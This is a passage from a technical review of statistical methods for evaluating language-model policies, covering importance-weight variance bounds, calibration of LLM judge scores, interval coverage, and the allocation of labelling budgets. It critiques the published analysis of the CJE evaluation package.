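$$\mathrm{Var}(WY) \ge \mathbb{E}\bigl[W^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X,A)\bigr].$$

Let $\sigma_G^2$ be the smallest label-noise variance of any response in $G$. Restricting the right-hand side to responses in $G$ shows that it is at least $\sigma_G^2\,\mathbb{E}[W^2\mathbf{1}_G]$, where $\mathbf{1}_G$ is 1 for responses in $G$ and 0 otherwise.

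Finally, calculate $\mathbb{E}[W^2\mathbf{1}_G]$. True weights turn the logging policy's share of $G$ into the new policy's, so the logged responses in $G$ have an average weight of $\alpha/\beta$. Let $\chi^2$ be the variance of their weights divided by the square of that average. Their mean squared weight is $(\alpha/\beta)^2(1+\chi^2)$, and they make up a share $\beta$ of the log, so

$$\mathbb{E}[W^2\mathbf{1}_G] = \frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}(1+\chi^2).$$

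Dividing the variance by $n$ and taking the square root gives the bound:

$$\mathrm{SE} \ge \frac{\sigma_G}{\sqrt n}\times\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt\beta}\times\sqrt{1+\chi^2}.$$

The factor $\alpha/\sqrt\beta$ is the penalty for poor coverage of $G$. The factor $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ measures how differently the two policies distribute probability among the responses in $G$.

In the Arena experiment, $G$ contains every response whose average log-probability per token under the new policy is above a cutoff. Landesberg set the cutoff so that 90% of the new policy's own responses pass it, which makes $\alpha = 0.9$.

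### Does poor coverage explain the failure?

Landesberg reports $\beta$ and the product of the last two factors for each policy. The remaining columns below are calculated from these figures and the raw effective sample sizes and are not part of the published analysis.

| New policy | $\beta$ | Reported product | Coverage factor | Implied mismatch factor | Maximum product given the raw ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
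| Clone | 79.6% | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Parallel universe | 49.4% | 60.5 | 1.3 | 47 | 13 |
| Premium | 19.0% | 23.8 | 2.1 | 12 | 12 |
| Unhelpful | 25.6% | 37.6 | 1.8 | 21 | 16 |

Poor coverage of $G$ alone would inflate the standard error by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1 for the three policies that differ from the base, so most of the reported inflation comes from mismatch within $G$. The parallel-universe policy has the best coverage of the three but the largest product.

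The last column shows an inconsistency. The product is the square root of $\mathbb{E}[W^2\mathbf{1}_G]$, which cannot exceed the square root of $\mathbb{E}[W^2]$, or $\sqrt{n/\mathrm{ESS}}$. The reported products for the same three policies are two to five times higher than this limit. One possible reason is that the calculation rescaled the weights within $G$ and used an assumed $\alpha$ of 0.9, although the raw weights put much less of the new policy's probability there. The clone's $\beta$ is also odd, since a copy of the logging policy should have a $\beta$ of 90%.

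Even at the maximum products, mismatch could contribute a factor of about 6 to 10, more than coverage does. Mismatch within $G$ can be seen as poor coverage at a finer scale, because the log lacks the particular responses that the new policy prefers, but $\beta$ does not measure this finer-scale coverage. Landesberg recommends against relying on logged data alone if $\beta$ is below 0.70, yet at that level the coverage factor is only 1.08.

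Passing the 0.70 threshold is not much reassurance either. If the logging policy samples at a lower temperature than the new policy, it mostly generates responses to which the new policy also assigns high probability. Nearly all of these responses could pass the cutoff, giving a high $\beta$, even though the weights vary enormously.

The bound has two further problems as an explanation of these results:

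- **Label noise.** The bound is proportional to $\sigma_G$, the noise left once the prompt and response are fixed. The weighted estimators in the experiment average calibrated judge scores, and the judge ran at a temperature of 0, so rescoring the same response should give nearly the same score. With $\sigma_G$ close to zero, the bound is also close to zero.
- **True weights.** The third step of the derivation does not hold for smoothed weights. Their mean square is at most about 1.2, so the same calculation would inflate the standard error by no more than about 10%. The observed error of 0.025 is also hard to reconcile with a large minimum error.

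Landesberg acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate poor coverage from errors in the token probabilities, but argues that smoothing would have improved the rankings more if those errors were the only problem. This argument fails if smoothing also removes most of the differences between policies.

A separate simulation avoided errors in the probabilities by using exact weights. Landesberg generated sequences of 25 to 400 tokens from a 1,000-token vocabulary and compared policies that differed by various amounts. For the medium and large differences, $\beta$ fell from above 0.8 at 25 tokens to below 0.01 at 400, and the weighted estimator's error grew from about 0.02 to about 0.5. The plug-in's error stayed near 0.01.

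The simulation is good evidence that the weights fail as responses get longer, even when the weights are exact. But its outcome depended only on the first token, so weighting by the first token's ratio alone would have avoided the growth in error. On the Arena prompts, $\beta$ was between 19% and 49% for the three policies that differ from the base, so coverage had fallen far less than in the simulation.

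### Why Arena is a weak test of double robustness

An early release page for the CJE package, by Landesberg, called the doubly robust estimator the "most accurate" of three modes. The estimator only matched the plug-in, but this result is little evidence for or against double robustness because of how the correction was constructed in the experiment.

Each residual is the small difference between two fits of the same calibration map and includes no oracle label, so multiplying the residuals by raw weights mainly adds noise. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the correction can be as large as the typical residual times $\sqrt{n/\mathrm{ESS}}$. That factor is 12 to 16 for the three policies with tiny effective sample sizes, but at most 1.1 with smoothed weights. This would explain why smoothing improved the doubly robust estimator from 78.3% to 90.9%, since it made the correction negligible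 and left little more than the plug-in.

The choice of policies also left little plug-in bias for the correction to remove, because the error figures cover only policies to which the calibration map transports reasonably well.

A fair test would compute the residuals from oracle labels and use a policy for which the map is wrong but the weights are accurate. The Arena log would be poorly suited to this. Suppose the unhelpful policy's raw weights are accurate and the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.21. With oracle labels on all 4,961 logged responses, the correction would have a standard error of about 0.05, small enough to detect a bias of 0.31. With labels on only 5% of them, the standard error would be about 0.2. Labelling 50 fresh responses from the new policy would give a standard error of about 0.03 without any weights, if the residuals had the same spread.

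### Where logged responses can still help

Landesberg suggests that reweighting may still work for short outputs, policies nearly identical to the logging policy, and choices among a few tools. Under the log-normal model above, $\sigma^2$ must be at most 1.2 for the effective share to reach 30%. At a variance of 0.03 per token, that allows about 40 tokens. A 200-token response would need a variance per token of at most 0.006. An evaluator should check these limits with the raw weights, since smoothed weights pass almost automatically. Even identical policies can fail the check if the token probabilities are unreliable, as the clone's effective share of 26% shows.

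Reweighting logged responses is most promising when the policies choose among a few options. Suppose a system randomly sends half of its prompts to a small model and half to a large one, and the evaluator wants to estimate the value of always using the large one. Once a model is chosen, its response has the same probability under both policies, so that probability cancels out of the weight. Responses from the large model get a weight of 2, and the others get a weight of 0. The effective share is 50% regardless of response length, and the evaluator needs only a record of how the system made its choices, not token probabilities.

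Logs may also be useful for evaluating agents that act in real environments, where running a new policy can be expensive or risky. Stepwise correction could help there if the agent receives rewards along the way, and Landesberg lists it as future work. Other researchers avoid importance weights. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) trains a model on logged agent runs and uses it to simulate runs of the new agent. *OTROPE* (2026) proposes a method that uses optimal transport, a mathematical way of comparing distributions, and does not require response probabilities. Avoiding the weights removes their variance, but a simulator can be wrong about behaviour that the log does not contain, much as a calibration map can be wrong about a new policy.

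Logged oracle labels are useful even when reweighting won't work. The evaluator can fit a calibration map to them and apply it to fresh responses from the new policy, provided the map remains valid for that policy.

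## Why intervals that ignore the calibration map are too narrow

The plug-in estimator averages the calibration map's predictions, so the obvious standard error is the standard deviation of those predictions divided by $\sqrt n$. This formula treats the map as known, but the evaluator learned it from a limited number of labels, and different labels would have produced a different map and a different estimate. When labels are scarce, the error from learning the map can be far larger than the error the formula measures.

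If the map's prediction at a common judge score is 0.02 too high, every response with that score gets the same error. These errors do not cancel in the average, however many responses the judge scores. They also leave the spread of the predictions almost unchanged, so the usual standard error does not reflect them.

### A judge with three scores

The missing error is easiest to calculate for a judge that gives only three scores, because the calibration map is then the average label at each score. In an invented example, the judge scores 5,000 responses, the evaluator labels a random sample of 250 of them, and the labels at each score have a standard deviation of 0.2.

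| Judge score | Share of responses | True average label | Number of labels | Standard error of the measured average | Contribution to the estimate's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12.5% | 0.50 | 31 | 0.036 | 0.00002 |
| Middle | 75% | 0.70 | 188 | 0.015 | 0.00012 |
| High | 12.5% | 0.90 | 31 | 0.036 | 0.00002 |

Let $p_k$ be the true share of responses with score $k$ and $\mu_k$ their true average label, with hats for the measured values. The plug-in estimate is $\sum_k \hat p_k\hat\mu_k$, and its error splits exactly into two parts:

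$$\sum_k \hat p_k\hat\mu_k - V = \sum_k(\hat p_k - p_k)\,\mu_k + \sum_k \hat p_k(\hat\mu_k - \mu_k).$$

The first part depends on which responses the judge happened to score. Its variance is $\mathrm{Var}(m(Z))/n$, the variance of the ideal predictions divided by the number of scores. The usual standard error measures this variance, which here is $0.01/5{,}000 = 0.000002$.

The second part depends on which responses the evaluator happened to label. About $n_L p_k$ labels have score $k$, so $\hat\mu_k$ has a variance of about $\sigma_k^2/(n_L p_k)$, where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the labels at that score. Multiplying by $p_k^2$ and adding up gives

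$$\sum_k p_k^2\,\frac{\sigma_k^2}{n_L p_k} = \frac{1}{n_L}\sum_k p_k\sigma_k^2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid Z)]}{n_L}.$$

This is the residual term in the augmented estimator's variance. In the example it is $0.04/250 = 0.00016$, which is the sum of the table's last column. It is 80 times the variance that the usual standard error includes.

The match arises because, with this map as with an isotonic one, the augmented estimator reduces to the plug-in. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* builds its efficient estimator for yes/no verdicts from the same kind of map. The plug-in estimate is therefore as precise as these data generally allow, and only its reported standard error is wrong. For isotonic maps the calculation is approximate, but the missing variance is about the same if the labelled slice is large, random and drawn from the policy under evaluation.

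Survey statisticians have long used this structure, which they call *two-phase sampling*. They measure an easily obtained variable on a large sample and a harder-to-obtain one on a small part of it. *Optimum Allocation for Adaptive Multi-Wave Sampling in R* (2021) traces the design to a 1938 paper by Neyman. *CPU Simulation Using Two-Phase Stratified Sampling* (2026), which applies it to computer processors, splits the variance into one term for each phase and notes that the first becomes negligible when the first sample is much larger than the second. The usual standard error in LLM evaluation includes only this first term.

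### From missing variance to coverage

Let $w$ be the share of the total variance that a standard error leaves out. The reported standard error is then $\sqrt{1-w}$ times the true one. A nominal 95% interval extends 1.96 reported standard errors to either side, which is only $1.96\sqrt{1-w}$ true ones. If the estimate is unbiased and approximately normal, the coverage is

$$2\,\Phi\bigl(1.96\sqrt{1-w}\bigr) - 1.$$

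Leaving out a small share $w$ of the variance barely lowers coverage, which is still 94% at $w = 0.1$. Coverage is 83% at $w = 0.5$, then falls quickly to 46% at $w = 0.9$ and 16% at $w = 0.99$.

In the three-score example, the reported standard error is $\sqrt{0.000002} = 0.0014$ and the true one is $\sqrt{0.000162} = 0.0127$, nine times as large. The reported figure omits 98.8% of the variance, so a nominal 95% interval has coverage of about 17%. The evaluator would report a margin of ±0.003 when the correct one is ±0.025.

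Scoring more responses makes coverage worse. The table below keeps the 250 labels and changes only the number of judge scores.

| Responses scored | Reported standard error | True standard error | Coverage of the nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0045 | 0.0134 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 0.0032 | 0.0130 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 0.0014 | 0.0127 | 17% |
| 50,000 | 0.0004 | 0.0127 | 6% |

Going from 500 scores to 50,000 shrinks the reported standard error by a factor of ten and the true one by about 6%. Landesberg advises evaluators with a fixed number of labels to spread them over more prompts. That lowers the variance, but in this example the gain beyond 1,000 responses is very small. For yes/no labels, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* more usefully concludes that with an unlimited supply of judge scores, the interval's width depends only on the calibration labels, so evaluators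 can calculate how many labels they need for a desired width. A margin of ±0.02 in the three-score example would require at least 385 labels.

More labels help, but they do not correct the usual standard error, which includes the spread of the predictions but not the spread of the labels around them. Even if the evaluator labelled all 5,000 responses, the interval would cover the truth only 62% of the time.

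The mistake is just as easy to make without a fitted map. An evaluator could use the yes/no judge described earlier, which is right 80% of the time on both good and bad responses, to score a policy with a true pass rate of 80%. They could measure the judge's average error on 250 labeled responses, subtract it from the judge's pass rate on 5,000 other responses, and treat the correction as exact. By the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, the correction contributes 94% of the variance, and an interval that left it out would have coverage of about 36%.

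Ignoring the map's error matters less when comparing policies that share a map, because much of the error cancels in the difference. Suppose a second policy turns 5% of all responses from middle scores into high ones, which raises its true value by 0.01. The map's error then has a standard deviation of 0.0126 in each policy's estimated value but only 0.0019 in the estimated difference. This helps explain how CJE could order 98.7% of policy pairs correctly with 5,000 prompts and 5% labels, where the usual intervals for the individual values are far too narrow. This cancellation assumes that the same map is valid for both policies.

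### Bias and missing variance

Low coverage can have several causes, and the coverage figure alone is not enough to tell which. *Inference procedures in sequential trial emulation with survival outcomes*, a simulation study in medical statistics, lists four, taken from Morris and colleagues: the estimates are biased, the standard errors are too small, the estimates are not normally distributed, or the standard errors vary too much between samples. In LLM evaluation, three different problems fall under the first two causes.

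- **Biased raw scores.** This is the cause of the zero coverage in the Arena benchmark, and the remedy is calibration.
- **Omitted calibration variance.** The estimate is centred on the truth, but its standard error ignores the uncertainty in the map. The remedy is to count that uncertainty.
- **Bias in the fitted map.** The map's predictions are too high or too low on average for the policy in question, even over many repeated labelled slices. A wider interval hides this without fixing it. The remedy is the augmented estimator's correction, with labels from that policy.

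*Bias-eliminated coverage*, which the same medical study also reports, helps separate bias from missing variance. It is the share of intervals that contain the average of all the simulated estimates, even if that average is wrong. For raw judge scores it would be close to 95%, because those intervals are biased but have the right width. For the three-score example it would still be 17%.

Another way to check whether intervals are too narrow is to compare the average reported standard error with the actual spread of the estimates. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* reviewed 100 published simulations and found that 62% of those estimating a population quantity reported coverage, but only 34% reported the average estimated standard error, which this comparison requires.

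Landesberg divides each estimate's error by its reported standard error. The resulting ratios should have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With 5% of responses labelled, the ratios had a mean of 1.52 and a standard deviation of 9.01 when the standard errors ignored the calibration map's uncertainty.

The mean error is 1.52 standard errors, but those standard errors are nine times too small, so the bias is only 0.17 standard deviations of the actual scatter in the estimates. That bias alone would lower coverage from 95% to 94.7%, while the missing variance alone would lower it to about 17%. Measured coverage was 22%, so the omitted variance explains almost all of the shortfall. However, these figures pool three policies. If the map's estimates were too high for one policy and too low for another, the biases would partly cancel in the mean and increase the standard deviation instead.

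Landesberg's explanation of the plug-in's bias is less convincing. It attributes the bias to a covariance between the map and the responses being averaged, since the labelled responses are used to fit the map and are also among those averaged. In the three-score example, this overlap causes no bias. For any given set of scores, each $\hat\mu_k$ is correct on average as long as some responses with that score have labels, so the plug-in estimate is also correct on average. More likely sources of bias are excessive smoothing, the flat ends of an isotonic map, and labels from another policy.

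### The square-root rule

The same two variance terms show how to divide a budget between scores and labels. Write $\sigma_m^2$ for $\mathrm{Var}(m(Z))$ and $\sigma_r^2$ for $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid Z)]$, and let $c_S$ be the price of a judge score and $c_Y$ the price of a label. The aim is to minimise

$$\frac{\sigma_m^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{n_L} \quad\text{subject to}\quad c_S n + c_Y n_L = B.$$

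An extra dollar buys $1/c_S$ scores and reduces the first term by about $\sigma_m^2/(c_S n^2)$. Spent on labels, it reduces the second term by about $\sigma_r^2/(c_Y n_L^2)$. If these differ, moving money to the larger one lowers the variance, so at the optimum they are equal. Solving for the labelled share gives the *square-root rule*:

$$\frac{n_L}{n} = \sqrt{\frac{c_S}{c_Y}\cdot\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_m^2}}.$$

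If the result is above 1, the evaluator should label everything. Because of the square root, making labels 100 times more expensive reduces the optimal share by only a factor of ten.

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derived an equivalent rule about six months before the CJE paper. It uses the mean squared difference between the cheap rating and the expensive one, which equals $\sigma_r^2$ if the cheap rating is calibrated. Calibrating first can greatly change the recommended share of responses to label. In the public Arena sample, the raw judge scores have a mean squared error of about 0.053, slightly more than the variance of the labels, so under the rule the evaluator would label every response. After calibration, the error falls to about 0.044 and the recommended share is 60%.

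Equal returns per dollar also imply a simple check, which Landesberg calls the spend-balance rule. Rearranging the condition gives

$$\frac{\sigma_r^2/n_L}{\sigma_m^2/n} = \frac{c_Y n_L}{c_S n},$$

so at the optimum, the labels' share of the spending equals the calibration share of the variance, $w$. If $w$ is larger, the evaluator has bought too few labels.

### Reworking the paper's example

Landesberg applies the rule to 1,000 Arena responses with 50 labels. A judge score costs 6.4% as much as a label, so the whole evaluation costs as much as 114 labels, or about 25 cents. Labels account for 44% of that cost, but Landesberg attributes about 90% of the variance to calibration, so the evaluation has too few labels.

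To find the optimum, first recover the ratio of the two variances from $w$:

$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_m^2} = \frac{w\,n_L}{(1-w)\,n} = \frac{0.9\times 50}{0.1\times 1{,}000} = 0.45.$$

The optimal labelled share is then $\sqrt{0.064\times 0.45} = 17\%$. For the same money, the evaluator could buy 488 scores and 83 labels, which would cut the variance by 25%. Labels would then account for 73% of both the spending and the variance.

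This result contradicts a rule of thumb elsewhere in the paper, which is to collect more labels whenever the calibration share is above 50%. The right threshold depends on the prices. Here the share is 73% at the optimum, so an evaluator who followed the rule would spend too much on labels.

The bigger difficulty is that the introduction, a figure and the appendix give the calibration share at 5% labels as about 90%, while the methods and results sections say "over 50%". Both statements can be true, but they lead to very different decisions. The table shows the best use of the same budget for three values of the share, the last of which is implied by the standard deviation of 9.01, since $1 - 1/9.01^2 = 98.8\%$.

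| Calibration share at 50 labels | Implied variance ratio | Optimal labelled share | Scores and labels for the same budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 | 6% | 945 and 53 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 17% | 488 and 83 |
| 98.8% | 4.0 | 51% | 200 and 101 |

An evaluator who assumed that calibration contributed 50% of the variance would conclude that 50 labels were almost exactly right. At 98.8%, the optimal design uses twice as many labels and a fifth as many scores. Any method that underestimates the calibration variance therefore makes the interval too narrow and also leads evaluators to collect too few labels.

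The highest figure is probably closest to the truth. The paper's 90% comes from a resampling estimate of the calibration variance, which can be too small. Repeating the calculation with the standard deviations reported for 10%, 25% and 50% labels gives variance ratios of 3.9, 2.7 and 3.0. These ratios are similar, though they should be equal if the two-term formula is right. Sood's correlation of 0.39 between judge and oracle implies a ratio of 5.6 and a calibration share of 99%. These figures put the best labelled share for the Arena benchmark between 42% and 60%.

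When several policies share one calibration map, each label helps calibrate all of them, but each policy still needs its own judge scores. Landesberg shows that the optimal ratio of labels to prompts then rises with the square root of the number of policies, from 17% for one policy to 38% for five. This result again depends on transport.

### When the judge is not worth its price

An optimum near 50% raises the question of whether to buy judge scores at all. With the best allocation, the variance is $(\sqrt{c_S\sigma_m^2}+\sqrt{c_Y\sigma_r^2})^2/B$. Spending the whole budget on labels gives $c_Y(\sigma_m^2+\sigma_r^2)/B$. If $r = c_S/c_Y$ and we ignore the cost of generating responses, the judge improves precision only if the map explains more than

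$$\frac{4r}{(1+r)^2}$$

of the variance in the labels.

At the Arena prices, the threshold is 23% of the variance, or a correlation of 0.48. Sood's correlation implies only 15%, and the variance ratios above imply 20–27%, so the judge roughly breaks even. If a label cost 1,000 times as much as a score, as a physician's rating might, the threshold would be 0.4% and almost any informative judge would meet it. But a map that explains 15% of the variance cannot cut the cost of a given precision by more than 15%, even if the scores are free.

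Landesberg reports that evaluating all five policies with 5% labels costs $4.05, 14 times less than labelling every response, but the two evaluations differ greatly in precision. The same $4.05 would buy about 368 random labels for each policy, enough for a margin of about ±0.023 if all policies' labels vary as much as Sood found for the base policy. With the judge, the margin is about ±0.026 for the base policy, and this holds for the other four only if the calibration map transports to them. Labels alone would also give a valid estimate for the unhelpful policy, on which the map fails. The case for using the judge is stronger when ranking policies, because the map's errors partly cancel.

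The evaluator needs some labels before making any of these calculations, since both variances are unknown at the start. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this the "cold-start" problem. Landesberg suggests beginning a new domain with a large first batch, such as 2,000 prompts with 500 of them labelled, and using it to plan later evaluations. The labels also show how well the judge predicts the oracle, and therefore whether its scores are worth collecting.

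## Building intervals that include the calibration map's uncertainty

When labels are scarce, most of the error in an estimated policy value comes from which responses happened to get a label. An evaluator can calculate the size of that error from the residuals, or refit the calibration map to altered sets of labels and measure how much the estimate changes.

### The influence-function interval

The cross-fitting procedure already ends with a suitable standard error for the augmented estimator, based on the spread of the responses' contributions. With random labels, its square is approximately

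$$\widehat{\mathrm{SE}}^2 \approx \frac{s_m^2}{n} + \frac{s_r^2}{n_L},$$

where $s_m^2$ is the sample variance of the predictions and $s_r^2$ that of the out-of-fold residuals. In the earlier example of a judge with three scores, the two terms are 0.000002 and 0.00016. The interval is ±0.025, as it should be.

This interval includes the map's uncertainty, even though the map is not refitted to see how much it varies, because the correction removes the map's error. If the predictions are 0.02 too high at some score, the residuals there average about −0.02. The correction leaves the noise in the average residual, which the second term measures.

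The approximation gets worse with very few labels. The multiplier 1.96 assumes a known standard error, but $s_r^2$ is an estimate. The *t* distribution accounts for this and gives a multiplier of about 2.20 with 12 labels. Using 1.96 instead would give about 92% coverage, even if everything else were ideal. The formula also omits some second-order variation from the map, which is small with hundreds of labels but may not be with a dozen.

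### The jackknife

Landesberg first tried a *jackknife*, which measures how much the plug-in estimate changes when some of the labels are missing:

1. Split the labelled slice into $K$ folds, five by default.
2. Leave out fold $k$, refit the map to the other labels, and recompute the plug-in estimate over all $n$ responses. Call the result $\hat V^{(-k)}$.
3. Do this for every fold, and let $\bar V$ be the average of the $K$ results.
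4. Estimate the calibration variance as

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}_{\text{cal}} = \frac{K-1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(\hat V^{(-k)} - \bar V\bigr)^2.$$

5. Add the usual variance of the plug-in estimate, $s_m^2/n$, take the square root, and extend the interval 1.96 of these standard errors to either side.

Any two refits share most of their labels and so differ little, which is why the formula multiplies the sum of squares by $(K-1)/K$ instead of dividing it by $K-1$ as an ordinary variance would. For a simple average of labels, leaving out fold $k$ moves the estimate by only $1/(K-1)$ of the distance between that fold's average and the overall average. Substituting this into the formula gives $\sum_k(\bar Y_k - \bar Y)^2/(K(K-1))$, the textbook variance of an average of $K$ independent numbers. With five folds, the jackknife therefore estimates a variance from effectively five observations.

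Such an estimate is unstable. If the five refits give 0.744, 0.752, 0.749, 0.757 and 0.748, the calibration standard error is 0.0087. Changing the fourth refit to 0.750 lowers it to 0.0053.

### Counting the same variance twice

The plug-in estimator's usual standard error omits the uncertainty from which labels were drawn, so it needs the jackknife's extra term, which estimates that uncertainty by refitting. Adding the term to the influence-function interval would count the same uncertainty twice, because $s_r^2/n_L$ already measures it.

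In the three-score example, each method estimates the labels' contribution to the variance at about 0.00016. Adding both estimates counts that contribution twice and gives a standard error of 0.018 instead of 0.0127. The interval would be 41% too wide, with coverage above 99%. Landesberg's appendix could lead readers to make this mistake, because it gives "main" variance plus calibration variance as the total for any estimator with influence-function contributions, which is wrong for the augmented estimator. One can still use a jackknife with that estimator, but only if the result replaces $s_r^2/n_L$ and is added to $s_m^2/n$.

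### Resampling prompts and refitting the map

The method Landesberg finally recommends is a *bootstrap*, which imitates repeated studies by drawing new samples from the data:

1. Compute the augmented estimate for each policy from the real data.
2. Draw as many prompts as the data contain, with replacement. Each prompt brings all its responses, judge scores and labels with it.
3. If the new sample has fewer than 30 labels, discard it and draw again.
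4. Refit the map to the sample's labels and recompute every policy's augmented estimate.
5. Repeat until there are 2,000 estimates for each policy. The interval runs from the 2.5th percentile to the 97.5th.

Resampling whole prompts keeps together responses that are likely to be good or bad together. Assigning folds by prompt, as in ordinary cross-fitting, also keeps all copies of a prompt in the same fold, so the calibration map is never trained on a copy of a label it has to predict.

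The bootstrap accounts for variation in the prompts, the labels and the fitted map. Its intervals can be asymmetric because it uses percentiles. It does not account for uncertainty about which kind of map to use, since the procedure chooses between the score-only and two-stage maps once, on the full data. Like the other two methods, it assumes that a borrowed map transports to the new policy.

Step 3 discards the bootstrap samples with the fewest labels, which makes the bootstrap's spread too small when the data contain only about 30 labels. With 30 labels among 600 prompts, the remaining samples would contain about 34 labels on average, and the spread would be roughly 6% too small.

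### The coverage experiment

To compare the methods, Landesberg drew samples of 250 to 2,500 prompts from the Arena data, with 50 random seeds for each setting, and computed intervals for three policies. The table shows how many of the nominal 95% intervals contained the reference value.

| Prompts | Labelled | Map treated as fixed | Jackknife | Bootstrap, 500 samples | Bootstrap, 2,000 samples |
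|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5% | 21% | 85% | 94% | 93% |
| 250 | 25% | 43% | 86% | 95% | 97% |
| 500 | 5% | 28% | 89% | 96% | 97% |
| 500 | 25% | 40% | 84% | 98% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 21% | 75% | 95% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 35% | 83% | 95% | 95% |
| 2,500 | 5% | 15% | 70% | 97% | 97% |
| 2,500 | 25% | 52% | 85% | 98% | 99% |

Intervals that treated the calibration map as fixed had 15–52% coverage, jackknife intervals had 70–89%, and bootstrap intervals with the augmented estimator had 93–99%. Using 500 bootstrap samples instead of 2,000 made almost no difference.

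The next table combines all four sample sizes and adds two label fractions. It also gives the spread of the standardised errors (each error divided by its reported standard error), which should be 1.

| Labelled | Coverage: fixed map | Coverage: jackknife | Coverage: bootstrap | Spread of standardised errors: fixed map | Spread: jackknife | Spread: bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22% | 80% | 95% | 9.01 | 3.11 | 0.98 |
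| 10% | 30% | 80% | 96% | 6.34 | 2.52 | 0.98 |
| 25% | 42% | 84% | 97% | 3.46 | 2.09 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 56% | 87% | 97% | 2.63 | 1.96 | 0.92 |

The gaps between the methods are far too large to be chance, but differences of a few points within the bootstrap columns could be. Each setting has 150 intervals, so a coverage figure near 95% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The standard error could be larger because the three policies' intervals in each run share prompts.

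The 97–99% coverage may also slightly overstate how well the bootstrap would perform on new prompts. The samples come from a fixed pool of 4,961 prompts, and the larger samples include much of it. If the reference value is the average label over that pool, the estimates vary less around it than they would around the average over a wider population. A rough correction for this predicts a spread of 0.94 at 50% labels, close to the reported 0.92. Coverage for new prompts would then be nearer 95%, which is still good.

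### Why the jackknife fell short

Landesberg explains the jackknife's low coverage mainly by bias in the plug-in estimator, which the jackknife does not correct. The standardised errors do not support this. At 5% labels, the jackknife's standardised errors had a mean of 0.48 and a standard deviation of 3.11. The mean was therefore about 0.15 standard deviations from zero, and a bias of that size would lower coverage from 95% to only about 94.7%. With half of the responses labelled, the mean was −0.05, so there was almost no average bias, but coverage was still only 87%. However, opposite biases for different policies could cancel in these averages.

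The small number of folds is a better explanation, though Landesberg does not mention it. Five folds leave four degrees of freedom for estimating the calibration variance, and calibration contributes nearly all the variance. The standardised error then follows approximately a *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom, for which

$$P(|t_4| < 1.96) \approx 0.88.$$

A five-fold jackknife interval with the normal multiplier of 1.96 would have about 88% coverage even if the estimate were unbiased and the jackknife variance were correct on average. The right multiplier is 2.78, which makes the interval 42% wider. With 20 folds, 1.96 would give between 93% and 94% coverage.

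That accounts for about half of the shortfall at 5% labels, where coverage was 80%. To explain the rest, the standard errors would also have to be 22% too small. The spread of 3.11 exceeds the 1.41 expected from this *t* distribution, so some of the standard errors must have been far too small. Perhaps the five refits sometimes gave similar results by chance.

At 5% labels, coverage fell from 85% with 250 prompts to 70% with 2,500, which is harder to explain. A constant bias would have this effect, since it grows relative to the standard error as the standard error shrinks, but it should also have lowered coverage at 25% labels, where coverage stayed between 83% and 86%.

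The experiment can't separate these causes because the recommended method replaces both the plug-in estimator with the augmented one and the jackknife with the bootstrap. Testing a jackknife with 20 folds, a bootstrap of the plug-in estimate and an influence-function interval for the augmented estimate would have shown which change mattered.

### Is the bootstrap valid for isotonic maps?

The ordinary bootstrap fails for the value of an isotonic fit at a single point on a continuous scale. The fit is a step function, and changing a few labels can merge two steps or split one, which makes the fitted value jump. The error in the fitted value shrinks as $n^{-1/3}$ and does not become normal, and resampling the data does not reproduce its distribution.

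An average over all responses usually behaves much better. When the algorithm pools two groups of labels, one group's predictions rise and the other's fall, so the jumps largely cancel. With the three-score judge, the problem does not arise if the measured averages are in increasing order, because the plug-in estimate is then a smooth function of a few averages.

The augmented estimator gives further protection because its correction cancels the calibration map's errors to first order when the labels are a random sample of the policy's own responses. The bootstrap then mainly approximates the distribution of an average, which it does well.

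This argument gives a reason to expect the bootstrap to work, but Landesberg does not prove that it does. The jackknife proof assumes that the estimate changes smoothly with the map, and the paper concedes that isotonic regression's lack of smoothness "complicates formal guarantees". The case for both methods therefore rests on the experiment.

The argument is weakest when a calibration map fitted to the base policy's labels is applied to a new policy that has no labels. Suppose nearly all of the new policy's responses score between 0.94 and 0.95, where the base policy has few labels. The new policy's estimate is then close to the fitted map's value at a single point, and the new policy has no residuals to correct it. The bootstrap's coverage might be poor here even if the true map is the same for both policies.

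### A dozen labels or sixty?

The experiment's smallest setting is puzzling because it has only 12 or 13 labelled prompts (5 per cent of 250), while the published algorithm requires at least 30 labels in every bootstrap sample. If each of those prompts had one label, only about one sample in 100,000 would reach 30 by chance, so collecting 2,000 that do would take around 200 million draws for a single dataset.

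The runs may have pooled labels from several policies. If all five policies' responses to each chosen prompt were labelled, there would be 60 to 65 labels, well above the minimum. But Landesberg describes the labelled slice as coming from the logging policy, and the paper's cost figures imply 250 labels for 5% of 5,000 prompts, or one per prompt. The *CJE* documentation also refers to labelling 5% of the base policy's responses. The code may instead have used a lower minimum than the published algorithm, but the paper does not settle which explanation is correct.

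If the labels were pooled across policies, the residual correction would include errors measured on the policies under test. If they came only from the base policy, every policy would get the same correction, so the good coverage would depend on transport. In either case, the 93–94% coverage in this setting is poor evidence that a dozen labels are enough.

### Very small evaluations

Many evaluations use fewer than 100 prompts in total. Arawjo (2026) simulated such evaluations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* and warns against using bootstrap intervals for them. The accompanying Python package, evalstats, chooses an interval method based on the sample size and the type of score.

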